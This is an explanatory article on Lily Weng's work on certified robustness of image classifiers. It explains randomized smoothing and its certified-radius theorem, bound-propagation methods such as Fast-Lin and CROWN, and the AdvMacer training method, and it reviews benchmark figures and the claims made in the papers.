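# Lily Weng's work on randomized smoothing for certified robustness

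## How noise gives a classifier a robustness certificate

Randomized smoothing gives an image classifier a provable guarantee against small changes to its input. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs a neural network on each copy, and returns the class that the network picks most often. The size of that majority determines a distance within which no change to the image can alter the answer. Lily Weng, who publishes as Tsui-Wei Weng, studies such guarantees at the University of California San Diego. According to her UC San Diego profile page, *Lily Weng*, she is an assistant professor in the university's Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute and received her doctorate from MIT in 2020.

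In *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023), Linbo Liu, Trong Nghia Hoang, Lam Nguyen and Weng proposed two methods for enlarging that distance with little extra computation. AdvMacer trains a network, and EsbRS combines several trained networks. They published the paper at ICDM, a data mining conference, after presenting an earlier version, *Robust Randomized Smoothing via Two Cost-Effective Approaches* (2022), at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR.

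All this work addresses adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier labels an image x correctly but gives a different label when someone adds a small change δ. The altered image, x + δ, is an adversarial example. The change can be too slight for a person to notice, which is why Liu and colleagues point to self-driving cars and aircraft control as places where the weakness matters. The size of a change here means its ℓ2 (Euclidean) norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 1.0 is enough to move one value across its whole range of 255 brightness steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

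*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) divides defences into two kinds, empirical and certified. An empirical defence has survived the attacks that people have tried on it. The most successful is adversarial training, in which developers search for adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. The failure of one attack is little evidence that others will fail, and stronger attacks later defeated many defences that had looked sound. A certified defence comes with a proof that the prediction stays constant throughout some region around the input, whatever method an attacker uses.

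Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, distinguish the robust radius, the distance from a correctly classified input to the nearest point with a different label, from the certified radius, a lower bound that is usually smaller. A certified radius of 0.5 guarantees that no attack shorter than 0.5 succeeds, but one of length 0.6 might. Before smoothing, certificates came mainly from analysing the network itself, for instance by bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on the outputs layer by layer. Nobody had made such analysis work on networks large enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

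### The smoothing theorem

Smoothing avoids analysing the network. Call the ordinary neural network the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f picks most often when Gaussian noise disturbs the input:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that every pixel value receives an independent random draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The user chooses the noise level σ once for all inputs.

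Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most likely class on a noisy copy of x, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer at x + δ as at x for every change δ shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, maps a probability back to z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is about 1.28σ.

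*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a short, intuitive proof of the formula for the certified radius. The proof defines each class's score as Φ⁻¹ of its probability under noise. If the input moves a distance d, no score can change by more than d/σ, so the gap between the winner's score and the runner-up's shrinks by at most 2d/σ. The prediction cannot change until that gap closes, which takes a distance of at least σ/2 times the original gap, and this distance is the certified radius.

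The score can change only gradually because two nearby inputs have heavily overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so the share of each class within the cloud shifts gradually even if the base classifier switches abruptly from one class to another. The exact limit comes from the worst case among all base classifiers that return the winning class with probability p at x. The classifier whose probability falls fastest as the input moves in a given direction has a single flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. For this classifier, a move of length d takes the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), so the score drops by exactly d/σ. For every other base classifier, it drops by at most that much. Using Φ⁻¹ is worthwhile because a simpler bound on how fast the probability itself can change yields a radius that never exceeds about 0.63σ, even when the vote is almost unanimous.

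Cohen and colleagues also showed that the radius is the largest one provable from p_A and p_B alone. For any larger change to the input, some base classifier has the same two probabilities, but its smoothed version changes its prediction. Because the radius must hold even in this worst case, a particular network may be robust to much larger changes than its certificate guarantees. They constructed a smoothed classifier whose prediction never changes, but for which the theorem certifies only an arbitrarily small radius.

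The theorem makes no assumption about f, so f can have any size or architecture. This allowed Cohen and colleagues to certify predictions on ImageNet.

### Estimating the radius by sampling

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a procedure called CERTIFY, which Liu and colleagues use with the same settings.

CERTIFY first runs the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and takes the most frequent class as its candidate. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies and counts how often the candidate comes up. Fresh copies are needed because the candidate may have won partly through lucky draws, and reusing those draws would inflate its count. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method, converts the count into a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. The procedure assumes the worst case for p_B, that all the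 remaining probability belongs to one rival class. This shortens the radius formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with the lower bound in place of p_A. If the lower bound is not above one half, CERTIFY abstains and returns no certificate.

If the noise level is σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate class, the observed share is 0.99 and the lower bound is about 0.989. The certified radius is then 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.989) ≈ 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. With 60,000 votes, the lower bound is roughly 0.595 and the radius is only 0.12. With 50,300 votes, the candidate still has a majority in the sample, but the lower bound is just under one half, so the procedure abstains. Abstention is common in practice. Salman and colleagues measured abstention rates for Cohen and colleagues' best classifiers at each radius on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The rates ranged from 8% at the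 smallest radius to 29.5% at the larger ones.

The remaining 0.1% is the chance that unlucky random draws produce a false certificate for a given input. For a test set of 500 images, the size Liu and colleagues used, the expected number of false certificates is at most one half. A more practical limitation is that the certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, whereas a working system has to estimate the majority from a finite sample for each prediction. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can push the vote close to even and make the system abstain often, but can make it give a wrong class only with a small probability. The sampling is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for one ImageNet image, on a single graphics card of the time.

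The finite sample also limits the radius. If all 100,000 votes agree, the 99.9% lower bound on p_A is 0.001 raised to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is about 3.8. No input can therefore have a certified radius above about 3.8σ. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for these settings. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ.

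The largest radius that can be certified is about 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and about 1.9 at σ = 0.5. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with σ = 0.25, every method certified a good share of images at radius 0.75 and none at 1.0. With σ = 0.5, the share fell to zero between 1.75 and 2.0. These zeros follow from the noise level and the number of samples, so a better network would not remove them.

### Measuring a whole classifier

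A certificate belongs to one input. To compare classifiers, researchers summarize certificates over a test set, and three measures recur.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share that it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r, counting abstentions as failures. The two are equal at r = 0. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified inputs as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Liu and colleagues use it as their main measure of robustness, but Sun and colleagues object that gains on easy inputs raise it far more than gains on hard ones. An ACR also means little without the noise level σ, because the maximum certifiable radius grows with σ.

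Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how the measures change with the noise level. The ceilings in the second column follow from the 3.8σ limit.

| Noise level σ | Largest possible radius | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
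| 0.50 | 1.9 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.8 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

More noise can allow larger certificates, because the formula for R contains σ as a factor, but it also lowers accuracy. Noise hides the content of the image along with any adversarial change, so the base classifier makes more mistakes. In the table, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 makes it possible to certify 14% of images at radius 1.5, but clean accuracy falls by 30 percentage points.

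### Where there is room to improve

These figures come from networks that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images. An ordinary network does much worse when smoothed. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) compared smoothed versions of standard pretrained networks and noise-trained ones. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 4% for the standard network and 52% for the noise-trained one. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, the figures were 7% and 59%. The smoothed standard network on CIFAR-10 labelled only 10% of unaltered images correctly, the same as guessing among ten classes.

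The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and adding noise with σ = 0.5 to each of them changes the image by a typical length of about 28, compared with a certified radius of 1.15 in the example above. Images this noisy look very different from the training data of an ordinary network, so the network makes errors on them. This lowers p_A, which makes the radius small or causes CERTIFY to abstain. The basic remedy is to add Gaussian noise with the same σ to the training images while keeping their labels.

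Cohen and colleagues suspected that one could do better than this, perhaps by training the base classifier to maximize certified accuracy directly. Once the noise level and the number of samples are fixed, the radius that CERTIFY returns depends only on how consistently the base classifier gives the right answer under noise, so any improvement has to raise p_A. This can be done by changing how the base classifier is trained or by combining several networks. SmoothAdv (the adversarial training method of Salman, Yang and colleagues) and MACER had already gone beyond training with noise alone, and AdvMacer combines ideas from both. The theorem accepts any function as the base classifier, including a weighted average of several networks. EsbRS uses such an average, which will have a higher p_A than its members if their errors under noise partly cancel.

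## Weng's path from layer-by-layer bounds to smoothing

Weng's research on robustness goes back to 2017, according to the abstract of *Towards Trustworthy Deep Learning*, a talk she gave at the AI conference AAAI (Weng, 2024). She was then at MIT, where she and her co-authors first studied ordinary networks, with no added noise, and tried to find how far an input can move before the network's answer changes. Finding this distance exactly is NP-complete for the networks in common use, so no known method stays fast as the network grows. They instead looked for fast ways to compute a shorter distance within which the answer cannot change.

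### CLEVER: estimating robustness from slopes

A network gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest. If the top class leads another class by 3, and this lead can shrink by at most 2 for each unit of distance the input moves, the other class cannot overtake it within a distance of 1.5. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this rule in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, in which the safe distance is the lead divided by its steepest slope near the input.

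The steepest slope is hard to calculate for a deep network, so they estimated it with a method called CLEVER. It measures the slope at random points around the input and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to infer the steepest slope in the neighbourhood. It runs on large ImageNet networks such as ResNet and Inception-v3. A follow-up, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), adapted it to defences that hide a network's slopes from attackers. A CLEVER score is not a certificate, because if the sample misses a steep spot, the estimated slope can be too low and the distance too long.

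Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because the noise level sets a known limit on the slope of the Φ⁻¹ scores for any base classifier. Only the probabilities have to be estimated, and CERTIFY bounds the error in those estimates.

### Fast-Lin: a guarantee from straight lines

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, replaced the estimate with a proven bound. Their algorithm, Fast-Lin, propagates bounds through ReLU networks. Each neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs and passes on ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise.

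Suppose z can range from l to u as the input varies over some region. If l and u are both positive, the ReLU changes nothing, and if both are negative, its output is always zero. The difficult neurons are those with l below zero and u above it. Fast-Lin encloses each of these ReLUs between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

Because z is itself a weighted sum, applying these lines layer by layer gives bounds on the final scores that are linear functions of the input.

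A network with a single input x between −1 and 1 shows the advantage. Let z1 = 2x + 1 and z2 = 2 − x, and let the margin, the lead of the correct class over its rival, be

margin = 0.5 · ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − 1.2

The prediction is safe if the margin stays positive. The simplest approach bounds each neuron by a separate interval. Since z1 lies between −1 and 3, ReLU(z1) is at least 0, and since z2 lies between 1 and 3, ReLU(z2) is at least 1. The margin is then at least 0 + 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is negative, so this bound can't certify the prediction. The bound is too low because no single x gives both minimums. ReLU(z1) is 0 only when x is −0.5 or less, and ReLU(z2) is 1 only when x is 1.

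Fast-Lin keeps track of x. For z1, the lower line has slope 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so ReLU(z1) ≥ 0.75(2x + 1). Since z2 is always positive, ReLU(z2) is exactly 2 − x. Substituting both gives

margin ≥ 0.375(2x + 1) + (2 − x) − 1.2 = 1.175 − 0.25x

This is smallest at x = 1, where it equals 0.925, so the prediction is certified. The true minimum of the margin is 1.3.

The last step is just as simple with many inputs, because the minimum of a linear function over a ball is its value at the centre minus the ball's radius times a norm of its coefficients. In the example, this is 1.175 − 1 × 0.25. In a deep network, Fast-Lin repeats the calculation for each hidden layer, because the ranges found for one layer determine the lines for the next. It then searches for the largest region in which the margin over every rival class stays positive. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter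 derived the same layer-by-layer procedure in a different way.

On networks small enough for Reluplex, an exact method, Fast-Lin's certified distances were a third to a half of the true distances, and Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. On larger networks, the true distance lies between the certified distance and the distance of the shortest successful attack. The table gives average ℓ2 distances over 100 images. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

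| Network (layers × neurons per layer) | Fast-Lin certificate | CLEVER estimate | Shortest attack found | Fast-Lin time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.633 | 1.284 | 1.878 | 0.13 s |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.189 | 1.423 | 1.892 | 2.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.077 | 0.640 | 0.950 | 37 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 2,048 | 0.041 | 0.586 | 0.764 | 60 s |

The distance found by the attack is 3 times the certified distance in the first row and 18 times in the last. The lines leave some slack at every uncertain neuron, which accumulates with depth. A better algorithm could reduce this slack, but Weng and colleagues proved a limit for the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a certificate within a factor of about ln n of the true distance, where n is the number of neurons.

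### Tighter bounds, more architectures and faster training

In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) generalized Fast-Lin into a framework called CROWN. It covers activation functions other than ReLU, such as tanh and the sigmoid, and lets the slope of the lower line be chosen separately for each neuron. In the worked example, the steeper line ReLU(z1) ≥ z1 gives a lower bound of 0.5(2x + 1) + (2 − x) − 1.2 = 1.3, which is the true minimum.

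Fast-Lin was designed for fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the image. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extended the linear bounds to these layers and to pooling, batch normalization and residual blocks. It used the structure of convolutions to certify networks up to 17 times faster than earlier algorithms.

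A good certifier is of little use if the network was not trained for it. In *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2021), a small MNIST network with standard training had a certified accuracy of 0% against changes of up to 0.05 in every pixel value. SingleProp training raised this to 94%, while clean accuracy fell from 99% to 95%.

SingleProp penalizes wide bounds during training. The fastest earlier method, interval bound propagation (IBP), makes three passes through the network, one for the ordinary calculation and one for each of the upper and lower limits. SingleProp assumes that each neuron's range is centred on its ordinary value, so it makes only two passes, one for the ordinary calculation and one for half the range's width. This approximation cannot produce a false certificate, because a sound certifier checks the finished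 network.

According to the abstract of Weng's talk, SingleProp trains up to 13.5 times faster than earlier methods based on verification bounds. In the paper's timings, it was 1.5 to 2.2 times faster than IBP. The 13.5 figure matches a comparison with CROWN-IBP, which takes about 27 times as long as standard training, while SingleProp takes twice as long. But CROWN-IBP also gives higher certified accuracy. On a small CIFAR-10 network, with changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value, it reached 29.2%, compared with 26.0% for IBP and 24.5% for SingleProp.

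In the talk's abstract, Weng presents CLEVER, CNN-Cert and SingleProp as the three main steps of her robustness research. She mentions Fast-Lin only indirectly, as the earlier work that CNN-Cert generalized, and does not name randomized smoothing. The closest phrase is "enabling scalable defense", the last item in a list of follow-up topics. The rest of the talk is about interpreting what networks have learned.

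### Earlier papers on smoothing

Weng had nevertheless worked on smoothing before the 2023 paper, in a group at MIT and IBM led by first authors Jeet Mohapatra and Ching-Yun Ko. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), they improved the certificate without changing the classifier. The standard radius assumes the worst case, a base classifier with a flat boundary. The group measured both the winning class's probability and how steeply it changes as the input moves. A flat boundary produces the steepest possible change, so a gentler slope rules out the worst case and allows a larger certified region.

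The enlarged region extends furthest in the direction in which the winning class becomes more probable and least in the opposite direction, so it is not a ball. Its shortest extent determines the ℓ2 radius, which improved only marginally on CIFAR-10. The gains were much larger for the ℓ1 norm and for changes to the red channel alone.

Estimating the slope in every direction would require about 10 billion noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image. The group instead estimated only the few summary quantities that the formulas need, using 200,000 copies, twice CERTIFY's usual number. They also proved that adding information about ever higher derivatives would eventually make the certificate exact wherever the winning class has a probability above one half. They described their method, which stops at the first derivative, as a proof of concept.

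In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020; published at AISTATS 2021), the same group studied a side effect of the noise. When the base classifier assigns one class to a region of inputs surrounded by other classes, most noisy copies of an input near the region's edge can fall outside it. The smoothed classifier then assigns that input to another class, so the region shrinks. With enough noise, even an input at the centre is assigned to another class.

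Mohapatra and colleagues proved that a region that fits inside a ball of radius R disappears once σ exceeds R√(c/d), where c is the number of classes and d the number of input values. This threshold falls as d grows because the noise has a typical length of σ√d, so in high dimensions nearly all noisy copies land far from the input. They also proved that strong noise pushes back the tip of an unbounded region if the region fits inside a narrow enough cone. For CIFAR-10, the cone's sides must be less than 83° from its axis, so even an almost flat cone qualifies.

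All images with pixel values from 0 to 1 fit inside a ball of radius √d/2. The result for bounded regions implies that if a class's region lay entirely inside that ball, no image in the class could receive a certificate at σ = 0.71 or above. But Cohen and colleagues certified 41% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25 with σ = 1.00. The regions of those images' classes must therefore extend beyond the range of valid images, where many of the noisy copies fall.

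In the experiments, accuracy varied widely between classes. At σ = 0.12, smoothed classifiers trained on noisy images labelled 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles correctly. At σ = 1.00, accuracy ranged from 22% for cats to 68% for ships. Even without noise, an unsmoothed network's class accuracies ranged from 78% to 96%. Training on noisy images helps partly, since without it more than three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy at σ = 0.5. Using ten noisy copies of each training image instead of one raised the worst class's accuracy at σ = 1.00 from 22% to 28%, but using fifty lowered it to 3%.

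*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls this unevenness a "serious fairness issue" to be solved before smoothing is fully used in practice. The ACR averages over all classes, so it cannot show the unevenness.

### Comparing the two guarantees

| | Bound propagation | Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier certified | The network itself | The smoothed classifier |
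| Certainty | No chance of error from sampling | 99.9% confidence for each input at CERTIFY's usual settings |
| Norms | Any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1 (Fast-Lin) | ℓ2 directly, others by conversion |
| Scale in the original papers | MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with just over 10,000 neurons (Fast-Lin) | ImageNet networks |
| Time per input | 0.1 to 60 seconds for ℓ2 on one processor core (Fast-Lin) | 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 for ImageNet on one graphics card |

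The times were measured on different hardware and networks, so they show only rough magnitudes. They also exclude the time needed for ordinary predictions. A network certified by bound propagation still predicts in a single pass, whereas a smoothed classifier must process many noisy copies of each input.

The choice of norm matters most for large images. Dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d, where d is the number of pixel values in the image, gives a limit on the change to each value (an ℓ∞ radius). A radius of 1.15 then protects a CIFAR-10 image against a change of about 5 brightness steps in every value. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius allows less than one step. The problem remains with other kinds of noise. *Completing the Picture* (Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) showed that, for a large family of noise distributions, the largest radius that standard smoothing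 can certify shrinks as the dimension grows for every ℓp norm with p above 2.

In 2025, smoothing still scaled to larger networks than bound propagation. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, judge bound propagation infeasible for complex architectures and high-dimensional data, because carrying bounds through every layer takes too much time and memory. Smoothing needs only enough memory to hold the network, and it can divide the noisy copies of an input among any number of graphics cards. Direct comparisons of the time and memory each approach needs are rare. The main competition for verification tools, VNN-COMP, tests bound-based methods under common conditions but does not include smoothing.

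### Whether certificates provide security

Cullen and colleagues' main argument applies to both kinds of guarantee. A certificate gives a distance within which the prediction stays the same, but it does not show that the prediction is right. An image that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for the wrong class. In their extreme example, a classifier that gives every input the same class with a probability of 0.75 certifies everything but is useless. Researchers avoid this problem by counting only test images that the model classifies correctly, but the correct labels are not available once a system is deployed. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers, who can use them to rule out distances too short to be worth trying.

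A certificate on a suspicious image is still informative if the attacker's strength is limited. Suppose a received image has a certified radius of 1.15, and the attacker could have changed the original by at most 1.0. The original then lies within the certified region, so the classifier would have given it the same label. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee works under such a limit. But a real attacker need not stay within that limit, and may rotate the image or make changes that are small in some other norm.

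They also consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They agree that it can improve security, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent about other safeguards. Weng and her co-authors had given similar warnings. In *Higher-Order Certification*, Mohapatra and colleagues wrote that certificates could create a "false sense of security" and that a prediction can be highly robust but consistently wrong. In the SingleProp paper, Boopathy and colleagues cautioned that users might assume that a certificate for one norm also covers other kinds of change.

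## AdvMacer: training for a larger certified radius

Liu and colleagues built AdvMacer from SmoothAdv and MACER. It changes only the base classifier's training within randomized smoothing. It trains a network from scratch, so it cannot improve one that is already trained. Like SingleProp, it makes the certificate part of training.

### SmoothAdv and MACER

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces an error measure called the loss. A vote count does not provide this direction, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every vote unchanged. SmoothAdv and MACER therefore average the base classifier's class probabilities over m noisy copies of the image instead of counting its votes. Below, p_y is the average probability of the correct class, and p_r is the highest average probability among the other classes.

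SmoothAdv, by Salman, Yang and colleagues, is adversarial training for the smoothed classifier. For each training image x, it searches for

x̂ = the point within distance ε of x at which −log p_y is largest

The quantity −log p_y is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. It is zero when p_y is 1 and grows as p_y falls. The search takes T steps, each in the direction that raises the cross-entropy fastest. If a step leaves the allowed ball, the search moves back to the ball's edge. The network then learns to label noisy copies of x̂ correctly.

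MACER, by Zhai and colleagues, uses no attack. It keeps the unaltered image and adds a second term to the cross-entropy:

loss = −log p_y + λ · (σ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0), where ξ = Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_r)

The product σξ/2 is Cohen and colleagues' radius formula, with average probabilities in place of vote shares. The second term, weighted by λ, shrinks as this estimated radius grows and vanishes once ξ reaches γ. It applies only when the correct class has the highest average probability, since a misclassified image has no certified radius to enlarge.

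Liu and colleagues saw a weakness in each method. SmoothAdv often needs heavy tuning for every noise level. MACER needs about three times as many epochs (passes through the training set), and its models often have smaller certified radii despite higher clean accuracy.

### The combined loss

AdvMacer uses MACER's loss but evaluates both terms at the adversarial example x̂. Each training step has five parts:

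1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. For each image, run the SmoothAdv search to find x̂.
3. Add noise to x̂ m times and average the class probabilities.
4. If the correct class comes first, find the runner-up and compute ξ.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the cross-entropy for all the images, plus the radius term for those that x̂ did not push into a wrong class.

For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the settings are γ = 8 and λ = 12. If the correct class has an average probability of 0.90 at x̂ and the runner-up has 0.06, then ξ is 1.28 + 1.55, or about 2.84, and the estimated radius is 0.25 × 2.84 ≈ 0.71. The cross-entropy is −log 0.90 ≈ 0.11, and the radius term is 12 × 0.25 × (8 − 2.84) ≈ 15.5.

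How fast the two terms fall as the network improves matters more than their sizes. If the correct class gains a little probability and the runner-up stays the same, the radius term falls about 15 times as fast as the cross-entropy. At a probability of 0.99, it falls about 110 times as fast. The radius term vanishes only when the estimated radius reaches 4σ, slightly more than the 3.8σ maximum that CERTIFY can return, so it still affects training on images that the network already classifies with near certainty.

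The loss also jumps when the correct class and a wrong class are tied at 0.5. The cross-entropy there is 0.7, but the radius term is 24 as soon as the correct class is ahead, so correcting a mistake can raise the loss. This does not stop training from correcting mistakes, because each update follows the slope of the loss, which does not include the jump.

Liu and colleagues justify the choice of x̂ with a picture of the decision boundary. SmoothAdv moves the boundary just beyond x̂, whereas AdvMacer moves it further, which also leaves more room around x. They give no theorem, but part of the argument can be made exact. If x̂ is the point in the ball where the correct class is least probable, the class is at least as probable at x. The radius at x, computed with CERTIFY's formula σΦ⁻¹(p), is therefore at least as large as the radius at x̂. The search takes only one or two steps, so it finds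 this point only approximately.

### Results on three datasets

Liu and colleagues tested AdvMacer on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed digits, certifying 500 test images from each. On CIFAR-10, AdvMacer used the same attack settings and number of epochs as SmoothAdv, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the radius term. The table gives ACR, with clean accuracy in brackets.

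| CIFAR-10 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | Training time in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 0.541 (74.2%) | 0.735 (56.4%) | 0.758 (45.8%) | 15.5 / 15.5 / 8 |
| MACER | 0.518 (79.4%) | 0.682 (63.4%) | 0.768 (42.4%) | 32.8 at each σ |
| AdvMacer | 0.554 (76.0%) | 0.742 (58.4%) | 0.794 (47.6%) | 15.5 / 15.5 / 8 |

AdvMacer has the highest average certified radius (ACR) at every noise level. Its ACR is 2.4%, 1.0% and 4.7% higher than SmoothAdv's at the three levels, and it has higher clean accuracy than SmoothAdv with no extra training time. MACER has higher clean accuracy than AdvMacer at the two lower noise levels, by 3.4 and 5.0 percentage points.

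At σ = 0.25, AdvMacer has a certified accuracy of 48.4% at radius 0.75, compared with 45.0% for SmoothAdv, and the two tie at radius 0.5. At σ = 1.0, AdvMacer is ahead at every radius listed. At σ = 0.5, however, SmoothAdv is ahead at the largest radii, with 28.6% against 27.0% at radius 1.5 and 22.4% against 21.6% at radius 1.75.

These differences amount to a few images, and the paper has no error bars. At σ = 0.5, its certified accuracies imply a standard error of about 0.035 for an ACR measured on 500 images, which is five times AdvMacer's lead over SmoothAdv. The uncertainty in the lead is probably smaller, because both methods were tested on the same images, but the published figures are not enough to calculate it. Variation between training runs may matter less. Sun and colleagues trained their own method three times at each noise level, and its ACR had a standard deviation of at most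 0.0022.

On ImageNet, AdvMacer scored 0.537, 0.837 and 0.989 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.519, 0.801 and 0.971 for SmoothAdv and 0.438, 0.628 and 0.634 for MACER. It also had the highest clean accuracy at every level. SmoothAdv and AdvMacer both used the best SmoothAdv configuration from Salman, Yang and colleagues, which has one attack step and one noisy copy per image, so the average probability was computed from a single sample.

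The SVHN results are less clear. At σ = 0.5, AdvMacer had a higher ACR than SmoothAdv (0.572 vs. 0.552) but lower clean accuracy (67.8% vs. 71.2%). AdvMacer also trained with a larger attack radius (0.5 vs. 0.25), which can itself increase robustness and reduce accuracy, so this comparison does not show what the radius term contributed.

### Checking the cost claims

The paper's text says that AdvMacer improves on MACER's ACR by 7% at σ = 1.0 while training four times as fast. The radii it quotes, 0.554 and 0.518, belong to σ = 0.25, and the eight-hour training time belongs to σ = 1.0. According to the paper's own tables, AdvMacer is 6.9% better and 2.1 times as fast at σ = 0.25, and 3.4% better and 4.1 times as fast at σ = 1.0. At σ = 0.5, it is 8.8% better and 2.1 times as fast. (The larger gains that the paper gives for CIFAR-10, up to 15% over MACER and 8% over SmoothAdv, come from ensembles.)

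According to the abstract, AdvMacer also trains three times as fast as MACER. This is about right for CIFAR-10, but the speedup was 4.3 times on SVHN and only 1.5 times on ImageNet, where AdvMacer took 48 hours and MACER took 70. AdvMacer's ACR was up to 124% higher after equal training time, but that comparison used MACER models partway through their 440 epochs.

These times exclude the search for good settings. Liu and colleagues criticize SmoothAdv for its tuning, but AdvMacer keeps SmoothAdv's settings (ε, T and m) and adds λ, γ and β. The setting β controls how sharply the class probabilities concentrate on the top class. On CIFAR-10, AdvMacer used the same λ, γ and β at all noise levels, but λ ranged from 2 to 12 across datasets.

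### How AdvMacer compares with other methods

Liu and colleagues also compared AdvMacer with two other training methods on CIFAR-10. Consistency, by Jongheon Jeong and Jinwoo Shin, penalizes predictions that vary between noisy copies of the same image. *SmoothMix*, by Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021), builds on the observation that smoothed classifiers are often overconfident at adversarial images, which reduces the certified radius around the original. It blends each training image with an adversarial one and trains the network to be less confident as the blend moves away from the original.

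The comparison left out CAT-RS, which Jeong, Kim and Shin had introduced the year before in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022). CAT-RS adapts to each training image. If the network misclassifies some of an image's noisy copies, CAT-RS tends to train it only on the easier ones. If the network classifies them all correctly, CAT-RS searches nearby for harder noise.

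Sun and colleagues later evaluated all of these methods except AdvMacer. The table lists the ACRs they reported beside those in the 2023 paper, in the order σ = 0.25 / 0.5 / 1.0.

| CIFAR-10 | 2023 paper | 2025 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 0.541 / 0.735 / 0.758 | 0.544 / 0.684 / 0.790 |
| MACER | 0.518 / 0.682 / 0.768 | 0.529 / 0.680 / 0.760 |
| Consistency | 0.535 / 0.701 / 0.719 | 0.547 / 0.716 / 0.757 |
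| SmoothMix | 0.545 / 0.685 / 0.626 | 0.543 / 0.738 / 0.788 |
| AdvMacer | 0.554 / 0.742 / 0.794 | not tested |
| CAT-RS | not tested | 0.562 / 0.757 / 0.815 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | not tested | 0.564 / 0.760 / 0.844 |

The columns are not directly comparable. The 2023 figures come from the first 500 test images. The 2025 evaluation probably used all 10,000, since its SmoothAdv figures at the two lower noise levels exactly match those reported in the SmoothMix paper for the full test set. The trained models also differ. At σ = 0.5, SmoothAdv had a clean accuracy of 56.4% in the 2023 paper and 65.3% in the 2025 evaluation, a much larger gap than the choice of images is likely to explain.

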